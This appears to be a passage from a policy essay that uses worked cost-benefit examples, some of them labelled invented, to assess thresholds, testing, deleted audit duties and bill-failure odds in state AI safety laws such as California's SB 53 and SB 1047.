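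Bradford's argument depends on harm growing with size, which is doubtful for AI. His reasoning still works if legislators compare the cost with the developer's share of the risk instead of its size.

Suppose all developers' models together are expected to cause $2 billion of harm a year, and applying the full duties to every developer would prevent a quarter of it, or $500 million. If complying costs each developer $5 million a year, covering a developer is worthwhile only if its models account for at least 1 percent of the expected harm. A lower tier that costs $200,000 a year and prevents 30 percent as much harm is worthwhile for developers that account for at least about 0.13 percent.

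If each of the 45 small firms that a threshold might exempt has 0.1 percent of the risk, putting all of them under the full duties would cost $225 million and prevent $22.5 million of harm, so the exemption is right. If one of them has 20 percent but regulators cannot identify which, covering all 45 would prevent $122 million of harm, which is still less than the cost.

A cheap test could solve this problem. If every firm spent $200,000 on testing its models, and the tests reliably found the dangerous one, only that firm would need to take on the full duties. The total cost would be $14 million, and the duties would prevent about $100 million of harm. Testing is therefore better than covering or exempting all small developers when most are harmless but one or two may not be. The tests would have to be good, however, since a dangerous model they missed would remain exempt.

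### When the losses occur

An amendment can have no effect at first and a large one later, so which of two amendments weakens a bill more can depend on how many years you count. The audit requirement that California legislators deleted from SB 53 would not have started until 2030, whereas the higher revenue threshold applied as soon as the law took effect.

Suppose the audit would have provided 10 percent of the law's value each year from 2030. Suppose also that from 2028 there is always one lab with revenue between $100 million and $500 million and 8 percent of the risk. The higher threshold moves that lab to the lower tier, so the law loses 70 percent of that lab's 8 points, or 5.6 points a year.

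| Period | Average yearly loss from deleting the audit | Average yearly loss from the higher revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2029 | 0 | 2.8 points |
| 2026 to 2035 | 6 points | 4.5 points |

Over the first four years only the coverage edit matters, but over ten years the audit matters more. Two good reasons to give the later years less weight are that legislators may amend the law again before then and that nobody can predict with much confidence what AI developers will look like in 2035. A fixed threshold will also cover different developers by then, so each period needs its own estimate of the risk shares.

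### The chance that a broader bill fails

Comparing a broad bill with a narrow law is unfair if the broad bill would never have become law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so it protected nobody. CSIS finds a pattern among the state bills in which the most demanding versions fail and more modest ones become law.

The simplest correction is to multiply each version's value by its chance of becoming law. In the invented New York figures, adjusted for voluntary practice, the June text is worth 86 and the amended law 66. If the amended law was certain to be enacted once accepted, insisting on the June text made sense only with at least a 77 percent chance of it becoming law (66 ÷ 86).

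But legislators may try again after a bill fails, as California's did when they passed SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047. Suppose that if the June text had failed, New York would have enacted the amended version a year later. Over five years, accepting the amended law is worth 5 × 66 = 330. Insisting on the June text is worth 5 × 86 = 430 if it succeeds and 4 × 66 = 264 if it fails. The break-even chance of success falls to about 40 percent. Someone who thinks the governor would have vetoed the June text should therefore also say what they think legislators would have done next.

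A narrow law can also affect later laws. Hashim argues that Anthropic's leaked draft could use up the current interest in AI regulation and so forestall stronger rules. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a milder effect of this kind in other states, where legislators quickly moved toward its text after it passed. If a narrow definition spreads to three states, scoring only the first state's law would understate the harm.

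In California, the debate continued after the state passed a narrow law, SB 53. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and emergency shutdowns, two ideas that legislators had dropped or the governor had vetoed. None of this is law yet, and alarming events during 2026 may explain the order better than SB 53 does. Still, the order is a reason not to assume that every provision lost in one session is lost for good.
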